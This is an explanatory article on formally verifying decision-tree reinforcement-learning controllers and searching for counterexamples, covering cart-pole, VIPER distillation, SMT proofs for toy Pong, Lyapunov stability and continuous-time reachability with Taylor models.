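# Verifying Decision-Tree Controllers and Searching for Counterexamples in Reinforcement Learning: Scope and Limits

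## Controllers, decision trees, proofs and counterexamples

A controller is a rule that determines the next action of a machine, real or simulated, from its current state. Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its rule to increase the total reward. The resulting controller is usually a neural network with thousands of parameters or more, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them whether the network will ever steer the machine into a dangerous state.

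Engineers can check whether a controller fails in two broad ways. They can try to prove that it never fails, which becomes easier once they have copied its network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. Or they can run the controller in a simulator while a search algorithm looks for a run in which it fails. Both methods first require a precise definition of failure.

### The cart-pole task

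A controller must balance a pole hinged to the top of a cart by pushing the cart along a frictionless track. Gymnasium, an open-source library of practice environments, includes a version of this task called *Cart Pole*. It has four state variables: the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. The controller can push left or right, always with the same strength. Each episode starts with all four variables at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. The episode fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees (about 0.209 radians) or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track. Otherwise it stops after 500 steps.

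A policy is the rule the controller uses to pick an action in each state. The return is the total reward of one episode. In cart-pole every step earns one point, so the highest possible return is 500. Many papers use a more general form, which *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as the sum of γᵗ·R(sₜ) over all steps t. Here R(sₜ) is the reward in state sₜ, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

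To prove anything about a policy, one also needs a dynamics model: the equations that give the next state from the present state and action. For cart-pole they are short. The source code of OCaml's *package fehu*, which contains the task in the OCaml programming language, computes an auxiliary quantity q, then the pole's angular acceleration α and the cart's acceleration a:

```
q = (F + m·l·ω²·sin θ) / M
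α = (g·sin θ − q·cos θ) / (l·(4/3 − m·cos²θ / M))
a = q − m·l·α·cos θ / M
```

Here F is the push, +10 to the right or −10 to the left. The OCaml code sets gravity g to 9.8, the pole's mass m to 0.1, the combined mass M of cart and pole to 1.1, and half the pole's length l to 0.5. In each 0.02-second step, each position changes by 0.02 times its velocity, and each velocity by 0.02 times its acceleration.

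Suppose the cart is at rest and the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right without turning. A push to the right leaves the cart moving right at about 0.19 metres per second and the pole turning left, back towards upright, at about 0.28 radians per second. The policy then takes this new state as input and selects another action. The policy and environment form a closed loop, in which each action changes the policy's next input. The horizon of a result is the number of steps it covers. In cart-pole, a horizon of 500 steps is ten seconds.

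### Decision trees as policies

In a decision-tree policy, each inner node compares one state variable with a fixed threshold and each leaf holds an action. To find the action for a state, one starts at the top node and follows the outcome of each test down to a leaf.

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cart-pole tree with three tests and four leaves. The top node tests whether the pole is turning left or right. Below it, on each side, a second node tests whether the pole leans left or right. All four paths end in a push towards the side on which the pole leans, and the top test is nearly redundant because the two branches below it are almost the same. Trees of this size came close to the best possible return. With up to 16 leaves, their trees averaged a return of about 494, against about 493 for a neural network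 trained with a standard algorithm.

Each test on a single variable splits the state space along a plane perpendicular to that variable's axis. The states that follow the same path from the root to a leaf form a box, called the leaf region. Vos and Verwer's tree therefore divides the four-dimensional state space into four boxes, which are unbounded in cart position and cart velocity because the tree never tests those variables. Each state lies in exactly one box, and the action is the same throughout a box.

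*BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) describes an even smaller controller, found by evolutionary search. It pushes right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular velocity is above −0.30, and pushes left otherwise. Written as a tree, this rule has two tests and three boxes. It reached the full return of 500 in test episodes.

A decision tree that tests one variable at a time divides the state space into boxes, which do not suit every good policy. For example, a hand-written cart-pole rule in *CDT* (2020) pushes right whenever 3θ + ω is above zero, where θ is the pole's angle and ω is its angular velocity. The rule's boundary is a slanted line, which such a tree can only approximate with a staircase, and a finer staircase takes more tests.

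Vos and Verwer trained their tree directly, but it is more common to use distillation, in which a simpler model learns to imitate a trained one, the teacher. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the cart-pole teacher was a network with 38,531 parameters, and the trees learned from its actions over 750 episodes. An ordinary tree needs two numbers per inner node, one for the variable and one for the threshold, so even a full tree nine levels deep needs only 1,022.

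A decision tree distilled from a neural teacher is a different controller, so a proof about the tree applies only to the tree. The two can behave visibly differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), the neural teacher holds the pole upright, while the distilled tree, which can only switch between a few fixed forces, lets it swing within a band around upright.

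### The safety property

A safety property fixes three things: a set S₀ of allowed start states, a set S_safe of acceptable states, and a horizon n. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, write it as

∀ s₀ ∈ S₀, ∀ t ≤ n: sₜ ∈ S_safe

which reads: for every start state s₀ and every step t up to n, the state sₜ that the closed loop has then reached is safe. For cart-pole they take as S₀ all states whose four variables lie between −0.05 and 0.05. S_safe contains the states in which the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 0.2094 radians of upright, and n is 200.

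A high average return in cart-pole does not prove that a controller avoids failure from every start state, even though the reward counts exactly the steps before a failure. As König and colleagues point out, an average over sampled episodes can hide a few bad start states. If one start state in 10,000 leads to a fall, a test of 1,000 random episodes will miss the problem about nine times in ten.

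Verification means proving the property for every start state in S₀, and there are infinitely many of them. Falsification is the search for a single run that breaks it:

∃ s₀ ∈ S₀, ∃ t ≤ n: sₜ ∉ S_safe

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, note that verification and falsification differ only by a negation. In practice the difference is large. A falsifier can search the start states in any order, skip most of them, and stop at the first failure. It also requires fewer assumptions about the controller and the environment, and can often use a simulator whose equations nobody has written down. Anyone can then check the counterexample by replaying the failing run.

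Manganaris and colleagues stress that a controller is not guaranteed to be correct when falsification finds no counterexample, since the search may never have tried the start state that fails. A proof does rule out such failures, but only for the start states, horizon and dynamics model it assumes. For example, a proof based on a frictionless model does not cover a real cart with friction.

### How a verifier reaches its verdict

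One way to cover infinitely many start states is to encode the question as a formula for an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The solver decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a logical formula with arithmetic constraints. For ten steps of cart-pole, the formula has 44 main variables, four for each of the eleven moments from start to finish. Its constraints require that the first state lies in S₀, that each later state follows from the previous one according to the tree and the dynamics model, and that the pole or the cart is past its limit at some moment.

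The formula describes a failing run. If the solver finds values that satisfy it, those values are the counterexample, and if it proves there are none, the property holds. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), which introduced the tree-distillation method VIPER, sets up a ten-step check of cart-pole in this form.

A tree helps here because it adds only simple comparisons to the formula. Roughly speaking, the solver picks a leaf for each step of the run and tests whether the resulting inequalities have a common solution. If they don't, it can often rule out many other sequences of leaves at once. This is necessary because a tree with three leaves allows 59,049 sequences over ten steps. The rapid growth in sequences is one reason proofs have been limited to small systems.

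The other main approach computes the reachable set (all states the closed loop can reach from S₀) and checks whether it includes any unsafe states. The exact set usually has a complicated shape, so verifiers enclose it in a simpler one. This over-approximation contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones.

A single step of the two-test controller from *BASIL* shows where the extra states come from. All start states have an angular velocity above −0.30, so only the angle test divides them. The start states that get a push to the right have angles from −0.02 to 0.05 and angular velocities from −0.05 to 0.05. After one step of the equations above, their angles lie between about −0.021 and 0.051, and their angular velocities between about −0.35 and −0.23. The smallest box around these values includes the corner with angle 0.051 and angular velocity −0.35. No run reaches this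 corner, because only a pole that starts with an angular velocity of 0.05 can reach that angle, and its angular velocity after the push is about −0.23.

A verifier that works with boxes carries the empty corner into the next step, where more are added. If the enlarged set still avoids the unsafe states, so do all the real runs inside it, and the proof holds. If the set touches the unsafe region, the overlap may consist entirely of states that no run can reach, in which case the reported violation is a spurious counterexample. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the usual remedy for bounds that are too coarse to settle a question, which is to split the region and analyse each part separately. This gives tighter bounds but requires more computation.

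A verifier is sound if its "safe" verdict is always correct for the model it was given. It is complete if it can also prove every true property. Soundness alone is a weak requirement, since a program that never answers "safe" meets it. The box method above is sound but incomplete. Among tools for neural networks, Marzari and colleagues list the solver-based Marabou as sound and complete, and PyRAT, which relies on over-approximation, as sound only. Completeness requires solving the exact problem, which is NP-hard for common piecewise-linear neural networks, and in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

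### One decision or a whole run

Many published guarantees cover only a single decision but are easily mistaken for broader ones. Marzari and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that steers by lidar, a laser range sensor, and can go forward, turn left or turn right. Its policy is a neural network that scores each action, and the robot takes the highest-scoring one.

The single-step property requires that, when an obstacle is directly ahead, the robot does not choose "forward", even if sensor noise shifts each reading by up to a fixed amount. To check it, a verifier searches the box of all such readings for one where "forward" has the highest score. The check needs only the network, not a dynamics model, because it ends before the robot moves. Off-the-shelf tools for neural networks can run it, and Marzari and colleagues regard this as the most mature part of the field.

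The trajectory property requires that the robot never reach a collision state from any allowed start state. To check this, the verifier also needs the dynamics, and it must follow the closed loop from step to step while its over-approximation grows. Passing the single-step check does not guarantee this stronger property. A robot that always turns left in front of an obstacle passes that check but may still drive into the wall on its left. Small errors can also add up over a long run, even if the policy withstands sensor noise at every individual step.

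A failed single-step check does not always mean danger either, because the outcome depends on the steps that follow. For example, a requirement might be that a cart-pole controller never push left while the pole leans right by more than 0.1 radians. The *BASIL* rule violates this whenever the angular velocity is −0.30 or lower. But in those states the pole is already swinging back towards upright, and pushing left slows it before it overshoots.

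## Extracting and verifying a tree for Pong and cart-pole

The practice of distilling a neural policy into a tree in order to verify the tree began with VIPER ("Verifiability via Iterative Policy ExtRaction"). Bastani and colleagues applied it to two versions of the video game Pong, to cart-pole and to a simulated running robot. They proved that a tree never loses at a simplified Pong. For cart-pole, they proved that one tree keeps the pole up for ten steps and that a small region around upright is stable under another. For the Atari version of Pong, they could only show how far a state can change before the tree picks a different action, and they proved nothing about the robot.

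### The extraction loop

The simplest way to distil a policy is to let the teacher play, record the state and action at every step, and fit a tree to the records. This works badly over long runs because the tree eventually makes a mistake that leads to a state the teacher never visited. The tree has no examples for such states, so it is likely to make further mistakes there.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, addressed this problem with an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). It lets the student play and records what the teacher would have done in the states the student reaches. VIPER adds a weighting step to this loop:

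1. In the first round, let the teacher play M episodes. In every later round, let the latest tree play them.
2. For each visited state, record the action the teacher would choose there, whichever policy was playing.
3. Add these pairs of states and actions to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the whole collection, picking each pair with a probability proportional to the weight of its state.
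5. Fit a new tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree from the top down and looks at each node for the variable and threshold that best separate the actions.

After N rounds, VIPER returns the tree that performed best in validation. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten episodes.

The weight in step 4 is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward the teacher collects from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total reward if the agent takes action a once in s and the teacher plays from then on. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst possible action once. In Pong, it is close to zero just after the ball has left the paddle, because there is still time to correct a wrong move. It is large when the ball is about to land and the paddle can reach it by moving in only one direction. A state with a hundred times the weight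 of another enters the training set a hundred times as often, so CART will use more of its tests to get that state right.

Some teachers have no Q-function. Policy-gradient methods, for example, train a network that outputs a probability for each action. For such teachers, Bastani and colleagues replace Q(s, a) with the logarithm of the action's probability. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which uses VIPER as a baseline, replaces the weight with the gap between the network's scores for its two highest-scoring actions. Both weights measure how strongly the teacher prefers one action, which is only a proxy for how much reward depends on the choice.

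### Why some states deserve more weight

Bastani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small artificial task. In one instance, an agent starts at position 0 on a row numbered from −9 to 9 and has 30 steps. At position −8 it can step down to a goal worth 30 points. Position 9 is worth 29.5 points, and position −9 is a dead end worth nothing. The teacher walks left to −8, steps down and collects 30 points.

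Suppose the student can only choose between two policies, "always left" and "always right". "Always left" agrees with the teacher in nine of the ten positions it visits. In the other, −8, it walks past the goal into the dead end, so its return is 0. "Always right" disagrees with the teacher in nine of its ten positions but still collects 29.5 points. An algorithm that minimises disagreements would choose "always left".

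The remedy is to measure how much reward each action loses, V(s) − Q(s, π(s)), where π(s) is the student's action. A step to the right from position 0 loses nothing, since the teacher could still turn round and reach the goal in time. "Always right" loses half a point at position 8, where its next step ends at the smaller prize, while "always left" loses all 30 points at −8. Bastani and colleagues prove that the sum of these losses over a run equals the difference in return between teacher and student.

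VIPER's weight differs slightly from this loss. It uses the worst action instead of the student's, because the algorithm needs the weights before it fits the tree. In the example, an unavailable action ends the episode, so trying to step down anywhere other than −8 also forfeits 30 points. All positions from −8 to 8 then have the same weight, and the weighting has no effect. If only the available moves count, the weight is 30 at position −8, 0.5 at position 8 and zero everywhere else. The example therefore supports the theory's loss more directly than the algorithm's weight.

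### What the error bounds promise

Let the shortfall be the teacher's expected return minus the student's, and let T be the horizon. For a student that learns only from the teacher's own runs, and errs in a share ε of the states on them, Ross and colleagues quote the bound

shortfall ≤ T²·ε

In some tasks the shortfall really does grow this fast, because one early mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. For DAgger they prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the students satisfies

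shortfall ≤ u·T·ε + O(1)

Now ε is the lowest error rate that any policy of the student's type achieves on the states collected over all rounds. The factor u is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards, and O(1) is a term that does not grow with T. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to T. But in cart-pole, a wrong push at a bad moment can drop the pole and lose all the remaining reward, so u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than T²·ε.

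Q-DAgger, the theoretical version of VIPER, multiplies each error by the weight of its state. Bastani and colleagues prove, with high probability and after a number of rounds that grows roughly with T²,

shortfall ≤ T·ε_w + Õ(1)

where ε_w is the weighted error and Õ(1) may include logarithmic factors. The factor u has disappeared from the formula, but the weights inside ε_w do a similar job. Consider a cart-pole task with 200 steps, a value of 200 for u and a student that errs in 1% of states. The DAgger bound allows a shortfall of 400 points, which is useless because the whole return is only 200. If all the errors fall in states where the worst push costs at most one point, ε_w is at most 0.01 and the Q-DAgger bound allows about two points. If they all fall in states where a wrong push costs 200 points, the Q-DAgger bound is 400 as well. The new bound is better only for a student that is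 accurate in the critical states.

Neither guarantee strictly applies to decision trees. Both proofs need a loss that is convex in the student's parameters, and the loss of a decision tree is not. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and call their use of CART a heuristic. The case for weighting therefore depends on experiments. On Atari Pong, where the return is the points won minus the points lost, they compared the smallest trees that reached a given return:

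| Return (at most 21) | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

Fitted Q iteration trains a tree by reinforcement learning without a trained teacher. After 200,000 episodes of cart-pole, its return was only 104.3 out of 200.

Later results are more mixed. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled neural policies into about 40,000 smaller ones, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. Q-DAgger gave the best results on Atari games with a symbolic state, although the distilled policies performed worse than the neural ones on average. Some of the small policies solved Pong, which has 20 state variables, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. They could not use Q-DAgger on simulated robots because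 it did not work with the neural policies' continuous actions.

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) raises a more basic objection to imitation. A small tree has only a few tests, and training it to copy a complicated teacher can use them up on details that a simpler, equally good policy would not need. Critical-state weighting reduces this waste, but the tree is still trained to imitate a policy that may not suit a small tree.

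### Proving that a tree never loses at toy Pong

In toy Pong, a single player moves a paddle along the bottom edge of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high. The ball rebounds from the walls, the ceiling and the paddle without losing speed. The game ends when the ball reaches the bottom without hitting the paddle.

The state has five variables: the ball's position x and y, its velocity vₓ and v_y, and the paddle's position xₚ. The actions are left, right and stay. If L is half the length of the paddle, the unsafe states are those with

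y = 0 and |x − xₚ| ≥ L

Bastani and colleagues set L to 4 and let the ball's vertical speed lie between 1 and 2 units per step.

The property has no time limit, but an SMT formula can only describe a fixed number of steps. The proof therefore shows that the ball always comes back. Let Y₀ be the set of states with the ball in the upper half of the screen. If every run that starts in Y₀ returns to Y₀ within a fixed number of steps, the same argument applies from the new state, and so on forever. A ball that has dropped past the paddle never returns, so if the ball always comes back, the player never loses. The slowest ball takes 20 steps to fall from the ceiling to the bottom and 20 more to climb back, so the limit is 40 steps.

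In practice the check can be a little simpler. It only has to show that every ball that starts in the upper half and is falling moves upwards at some point within the 40 steps. Such a ball must have hit the paddle, and it then rises to the ceiling, bounces off and starts falling again in the upper half.

The next ingredient is a formula for the dynamics. While the ball is in free flight and the tree moves the paddle left at speed p, one step is

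x′ = x + vₓ, y′ = y + v_y, vₓ′ = vₓ, v_y′ = v_y, xₚ′ = xₚ − p

The ball's vₓ changes sign when it hits a side wall, and its v_y changes sign when it hits the ceiling or the paddle. The dynamics are linear in each case, and so are the conditions that separate the cases. The tree splits the state space further into leaf regions, using threshold tests that are also linear. Together, these conditions and tests divide the state space into pieces S₁, …, S_k. In each piece Sᵢ, a single linear rule, βᵢᵀs, gives the next state.

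The constraint for step t must apply the right rule in each piece:

φₜ = ⋀ᵢ (sₜ₋₁ ∈ Sᵢ ⇒ sₜ = βᵢᵀsₜ₋₁)

The large ⋀ means "and", so all k implications must hold. The paper has a large "or" here instead, which makes the constraint true whatever the next state is, because an implication holds automatically when its condition is false and every state lies outside all but one of the pieces. The ball could then jump anywhere on the screen between steps, so a solver would always find a "losing" run and could never prove the controller correct. With "and", the implications for the other pieces still hold automatically, but the one for the current piece fixes the next state.

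A reviewer of Bastani and colleagues' paper noticed the problem, but the published version still has "or". An independent reproduction of the experiment confirmed that the check needs "and". The "or" is almost certainly a misprint, because the printed formula could not have produced the proofs that the paper reports.

The full correctness property is

(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φ₄₀) ∧ s₀ ∈ Y₀ ⇒ (s₁ ∈ Y₀ ∨ … ∨ s₄₀ ∈ Y₀)

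Bastani and colleagues gave its negation to Z3, a widely used SMT solver:

φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φ₄₀ ∧ s₀ ∈ Y₀ ∧ s₁ ∉ Y₀ ∧ … ∧ s₄₀ ∉ Y₀

The formula describes a run that follows the rules of the game, in which the ball starts in the upper half and does not return there within 40 steps. It has 205 state variables, five for each of 41 moments. If no values satisfy the formula, the tree never loses.

### The counterexample and two repairs

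The teacher was a neural network with about 600 neurons. It reached the maximum return of 250 in all 50 test games, and so did the 31-node tree that VIPER extracted from it. But Z3 found a start state from which the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it.

The neural teacher did not fail from this start state, so distillation introduced the fault. This does not show that the teacher is safer, because Bastani and colleagues had no comparable proof for the network and could not tell whether it failed from other start states.

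They examined the failing run by hand and found two repairs. The first adds a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree had chosen badly. The second makes the paddle one unit longer, raising L from 4 to 4.5. With each repair, Z3 proved that no counterexample remained. Every check took just under five seconds.

The extra test is a more useful repair than the longer paddle because it improves the controller for the original game, while the longer paddle makes the game easier. A reviewer of Bastani and colleagues' paper reasonably asked why anyone would change the paddle instead of the policy. For a physical machine, lengthening the paddle would correspond to buying better hardware, which is sometimes possible but provides little information about the original controller.

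The proof also depends on the speed of the paddle, which the paper does not give. A reproduction of Bastani and colleagues' experiment initially used one unit per step, but no controller could win every game at that speed. For a ball that starts in the centre of the screen, a calculation in the reproduction gives a minimum speed of 1.5. The start set in the paper, read literally, is more demanding, because it restricts the ball but not the paddle. A ball at height 10 on the right-hand edge, falling straight down at two units per step, lands after five steps. A paddle that starts at the left-hand edge would have to travel about 26 units in that time. Relying on the proof therefore requires the exact start set and paddle speed from the code.

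The reproduction verified a tree. This tree was considerably larger than the original, and Z3 took about 38 seconds to verify it on a 2021 laptop.

### Ten steps of cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues' correctness proof was for a controller on a variant of cart-pole in which it had to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole upright. The teacher, a network with one hidden layer, reached the full return of 200 in 100 test episodes. VIPER reduced it to a tree with three nodes (one test and two leaves), which also reached 200.

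The property to prove was that the pole never tilts beyond a set limit from any state in the usual start set S₀:

s₀ ∈ S₀ ⇒ |θₜ| ≤ θ_max for every step t

The printed version joins the two parts with "and" instead of the arrow. Any start state outside S₀ would then satisfy the formula's negation, so a solver could return one as a meaningless counterexample.

Bastani and colleagues made the check possible by limiting it to ten steps and replacing the equations of motion with a linear approximation, sₜ₊₁ ≈ A·sₜ + B·aₜ, where aₜ is the push and A and B are fixed matrices. Z3 proved the simplified property in 1.5 seconds.

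In the standard version of the task, ten steps last a fifth of a second, or 5% of a 200-step episode. Even so, a controller that always pushes right would fail within that time, because under the usual equations it tips a motionless, upright pole past 12 degrees at the ninth step. The proof shows that the tree doesn't fail this quickly, but it doesn't rule out an oscillation that grows over several seconds. König and colleagues have since proved safety over much longer horizons for other cart-pole trees.

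The result is also weaker because Bastani and colleagues proved the property only for a linear approximation of the system. The approximation is quite accurate near upright: at 12 degrees, sin θ is about 0.7% smaller than θ, and cos θ is about 2% below 1. But extending the proof to the original model requires a limit on the total error over all ten steps, which they do not calculate. They suggest enclosing the true equations between piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds, which would make the proof valid for the original model. They also suggest looking for a set of states that the system never leaves, which would remove the ten-step limit, as the returning ball did in toy Pong.

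### Stability needed a different teacher

Stability requires a region around the upright resting state, called the region of attraction, from which every run converges to that state. This is stronger than keeping the pole up for a whole episode, which a controller can do without ever bringing the pole to rest.

Bastani and colleagues first trained a teacher network to balance the pole without moving the cart to the right. Both the network and the tree reached a perfect return, but neither was stable, because a perfect return required only that the pole not fall.

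They therefore replaced the neural teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a classical method that computes its actions from the equations of motion. It repeatedly approximates the system by a linear one and works out the best control for that approximation. When the pole is close to upright, the regulator has stability guarantees, at least for the linear approximation. It requires a dynamics model, but any proof of stability requires one too. The extracted tree again had one test and two leaves, but each leaf now held a linear formula for the force instead of a fixed push. The tree reached a return of 200.

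To prove stability, one looks for a Lyapunov function, a kind of artificial energy that falls along every run. It must be zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else in the region, and its rate of change must be negative everywhere except at rest. If the energy keeps falling, the system has to settle. Bastani and colleagues use the form V(s) = sᵀPs, where P is a matrix, so that the states with V(s) ≤ ρ form an ellipsoid around the resting state. The calculation has three steps:

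1. Take the leaf that contains the resting state, and use its linear formula as the controller.
2. Choose P so that V falls along every run of the linearised system.
3. Find the largest ρ for which V also falls throughout the ellipsoid under a more accurate model, in which polynomials of degree five replace the original equations.

The last step uses sum-of-squares optimisation. Proving that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but writing it as a sum of squares proves this immediately, and a solver can search for such a form efficiently. For the cart-pole tree, this took 3.9 seconds and gave ρ = 3.75. The resulting region contains every state whose four variables all lie within 0.03 of zero. This box has about 13% of the volume of the start set in the ten-step proof, but the guarantee inside it has no time limit.

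The tree complicates the argument because the central leaf's formula applies only inside that leaf's region. Bastani and colleagues take the overlap of the ellipsoid and the leaf region as the region of attraction. This is safe if the whole ellipsoid fits inside the leaf region. Otherwise, a run could start in the overlap and cross into the region where the other formula applies, and nobody has shown that V falls under that formula. One would then have to shrink the ellipsoid until it fits.

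For comparison, they tried to verify stability by checking small parts of the state space one after another. After more than ten minutes, this method had covered a region with 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume of the region found by optimisation. In 2018, it was the only way they knew to verify the stability of a neural controller.

Much better tools now exist. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that calculates guaranteed bounds on the change in V over a whole box of states. It splits boxes whose bounds are too coarse and handles tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. Unlike sum-of-squares methods, it does not need polynomial equations. The annual competition for neural-network verifiers has included a stability benchmark of this kind, for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables whose equations of motion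 are themselves approximated by a small network (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A tree is therefore no longer the only practical way to get a stability proof, though the problems are still small.

### Local robustness on Atari Pong

The real Atari game has an opponent, and the game's rules exist only as program code that runs in an emulator. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for how the ball, paddles and opponent move from one frame to the next, so they could not write the constraints φₜ or prove that the tree never loses. They turned instead to local robustness, which concerns a single decision and requires only the policy.

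The teacher was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q(s, a) directly from the screen image. The tree used numbers extracted from the image: the position and velocity of the ball, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of the player's paddle. The paper calls this state seven-dimensional but lists eight quantities. The tree had 769 nodes and matched the teacher's perfect average return of 21.

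A policy is ε-robust at a state s₀ if it picks the same action in every state whose variables each differ from those of s₀ by at most ε. One can easily find the largest such ε for a tree by calculating the distance from s₀ to each leaf region with a different action and taking the smallest. The distance to a region is the largest change that any single variable needs to enter it.

One can compute the robustness of the two-test cart-pole rule from *BASIL* by hand. Its thresholds are −0.02 for the angle and −0.30 for the angular velocity. In a state with angle 0.03 and angular velocity 0.10, the rule pushes right. It would push left only if the angle fell by 0.05 or the angular velocity fell by 0.40, so the rule is robust at this state to any change smaller than 0.05.

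Bastani and colleagues calculated this distance for the Pong tree at five random states. It ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took just under 2.9 seconds. For the larger DAgger tree with the same return, each calculation took 36 to 40 seconds.

They then ran the same test on a neural network with *Reluplex* (2017), an SMT solver for networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit has two linear cases. A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which is too many to try for most networks. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver starts without choosing a case for every unit. It temporarily allows some units to have outputs that don't match their inputs, repairs these mismatches as it runs, and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. The number of splits depends on the state,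 so the running time can vary widely.

*Reluplex* took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds at four of the five states, and had not finished after an hour at the fifth. It located the nearest change of action only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree.

This is strong evidence that the tree was easier to check in 2018, but the exact ratio means little. The network was a separate policy trained on the same short list of numbers as the tree, not the tree's teacher, which worked with images. Kohler and colleagues decline to compare verification times for trees and networks because the two require different software. Network verifiers have also changed since 2018. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, most of which use a graphics processor, and *Reluplex* is not among them.

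The robustness result is also much weaker than the toy Pong proof. It covers five states and shows only that the tree's action stays the same near each one. If the tree moves the paddle the wrong way in one of these states, a large ε means it also does so in all the nearby states.

Bastani and colleagues and a reviewer of their paper disagreed about how often the missing equations would be a problem outside video games. The reviewer objected that a full model of the environment is usually unavailable in real applications. Bastani and colleagues had already written in a footnote that models exist for most real robots, including the walking robot ATLAS. Both can be right, since engineers have equations for most robots, but these leave out or simplify effects such as friction and wear.

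Even an accurate model may be hard to put into a form that a solver can use. Bastani and colleagues also distilled a controller for half-cheetah, a two-legged runner in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The tree had 9,757 nodes and achieved a return of 4,014, against 4,189 for its neural teacher. MuJoCo can calculate the robot's next state, but it has to model feet that strike the ground, slide and lift off again. Another reviewer asked how to write the constraints for such tasks. The paper gives no such constraints, and the half-cheetah tree remained unverified.

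## Following sets of states through a tree in continuous time: a quadrotor and three classic tasks

Bastani and colleagues' formulas describe a run as a list of separate moments. This is exact for a video game, in which nothing happens between two frames. But a physical machine keeps moving, so a run that is safe at every listed moment can be unsafe in between.

Suppose a cart is moving right at 0.5 metres per second while its motor accelerates it to the left at 1 metre per second squared. The cart stops after half a second, 0.125 metres further on, and is back where it started after a full second. If there is a wall 0.1 metres ahead, a check at whole seconds finds the cart in the same safe place twice and misses the crash. Shorter steps leave less of the motion unchecked, but some still is, and each extra step makes the formula longer.

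In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) instead follow whole sets of states through every instant. They present their algorithm as the first to verify decision-tree policies directly in continuous time. They tested it on a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) and on the practice tasks cart-pole, acrobot and mountain-car.

### One control cycle

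The tree still selects an action u only at the start of each control period, which has a fixed length τ, based on the current state. The action stays constant until the next period, while the state x changes at a rate given by the differential equation ẋ = f(x, u).

The property requires every run from the start set to reach a goal set within the time limit without entering a set of error states on the way. For the quadrotor, the error states lie outside a corridor around the planned path, and the goal is an area at the corridor's end.

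The algorithm keeps a list of sets of states that it has yet to follow. It repeats four steps:

1. Take a set from the list.
2. Push the set down the tree. Where it crosses a threshold, split it and send each piece down its own branch, until every piece is at a leaf and has a single action.
3. Follow each piece through the differential equation for one control period. Compute one enclosure of all the states it passes through and another of the states in which it ends.
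4. Add the first enclosure to the reachable set, and put the second on the list for the next cycle.

If both enclosures always contain the true states, the final result contains every reachable state, so the method is sound. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes the same alternation for neural controllers but replaces the second step with bounds on the network's output.

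### Taylor models

Schilling and colleagues use Taylor models for the third step. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that covers the polynomial's error. In their example, the polynomial is p(x) = x² − x + 1, the remainder is [−0.5, 0.5], and x goes from −1 to 1. The polynomial ranges from 0.75 to 3 for these values of x, so the model represents all numbers from 0.25 to 3.5.

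To follow a set of moving states, the polynomial needs the start values and the time as its variables. For the cart above, with start position x₀ and start velocity v₀, it is

x(t) = x₀ + v₀·t − t²/2, v(t) = v₀ − t

The remainder is zero because these formulas are exact. The cart-pole equations have no such simple solution, so the polynomial only approximates the motion and the remainder has to cover the difference.

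Setting t to the end of the period gives the final states, and letting t range over the whole period encloses every state in between, including the extra 0.125 metres. The polynomials also preserve relationships between variables that a box loses, because they express both position and velocity in terms of the same start values.

### A worked example with two variables

Suppose the cart decides once per second with this tree:

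- If x ≤ 1, accelerate to the right at 1 metre per second squared.
- Otherwise, if v ≤ 0.2, coast.
- Otherwise, accelerate to the left at 1 metre per second squared.

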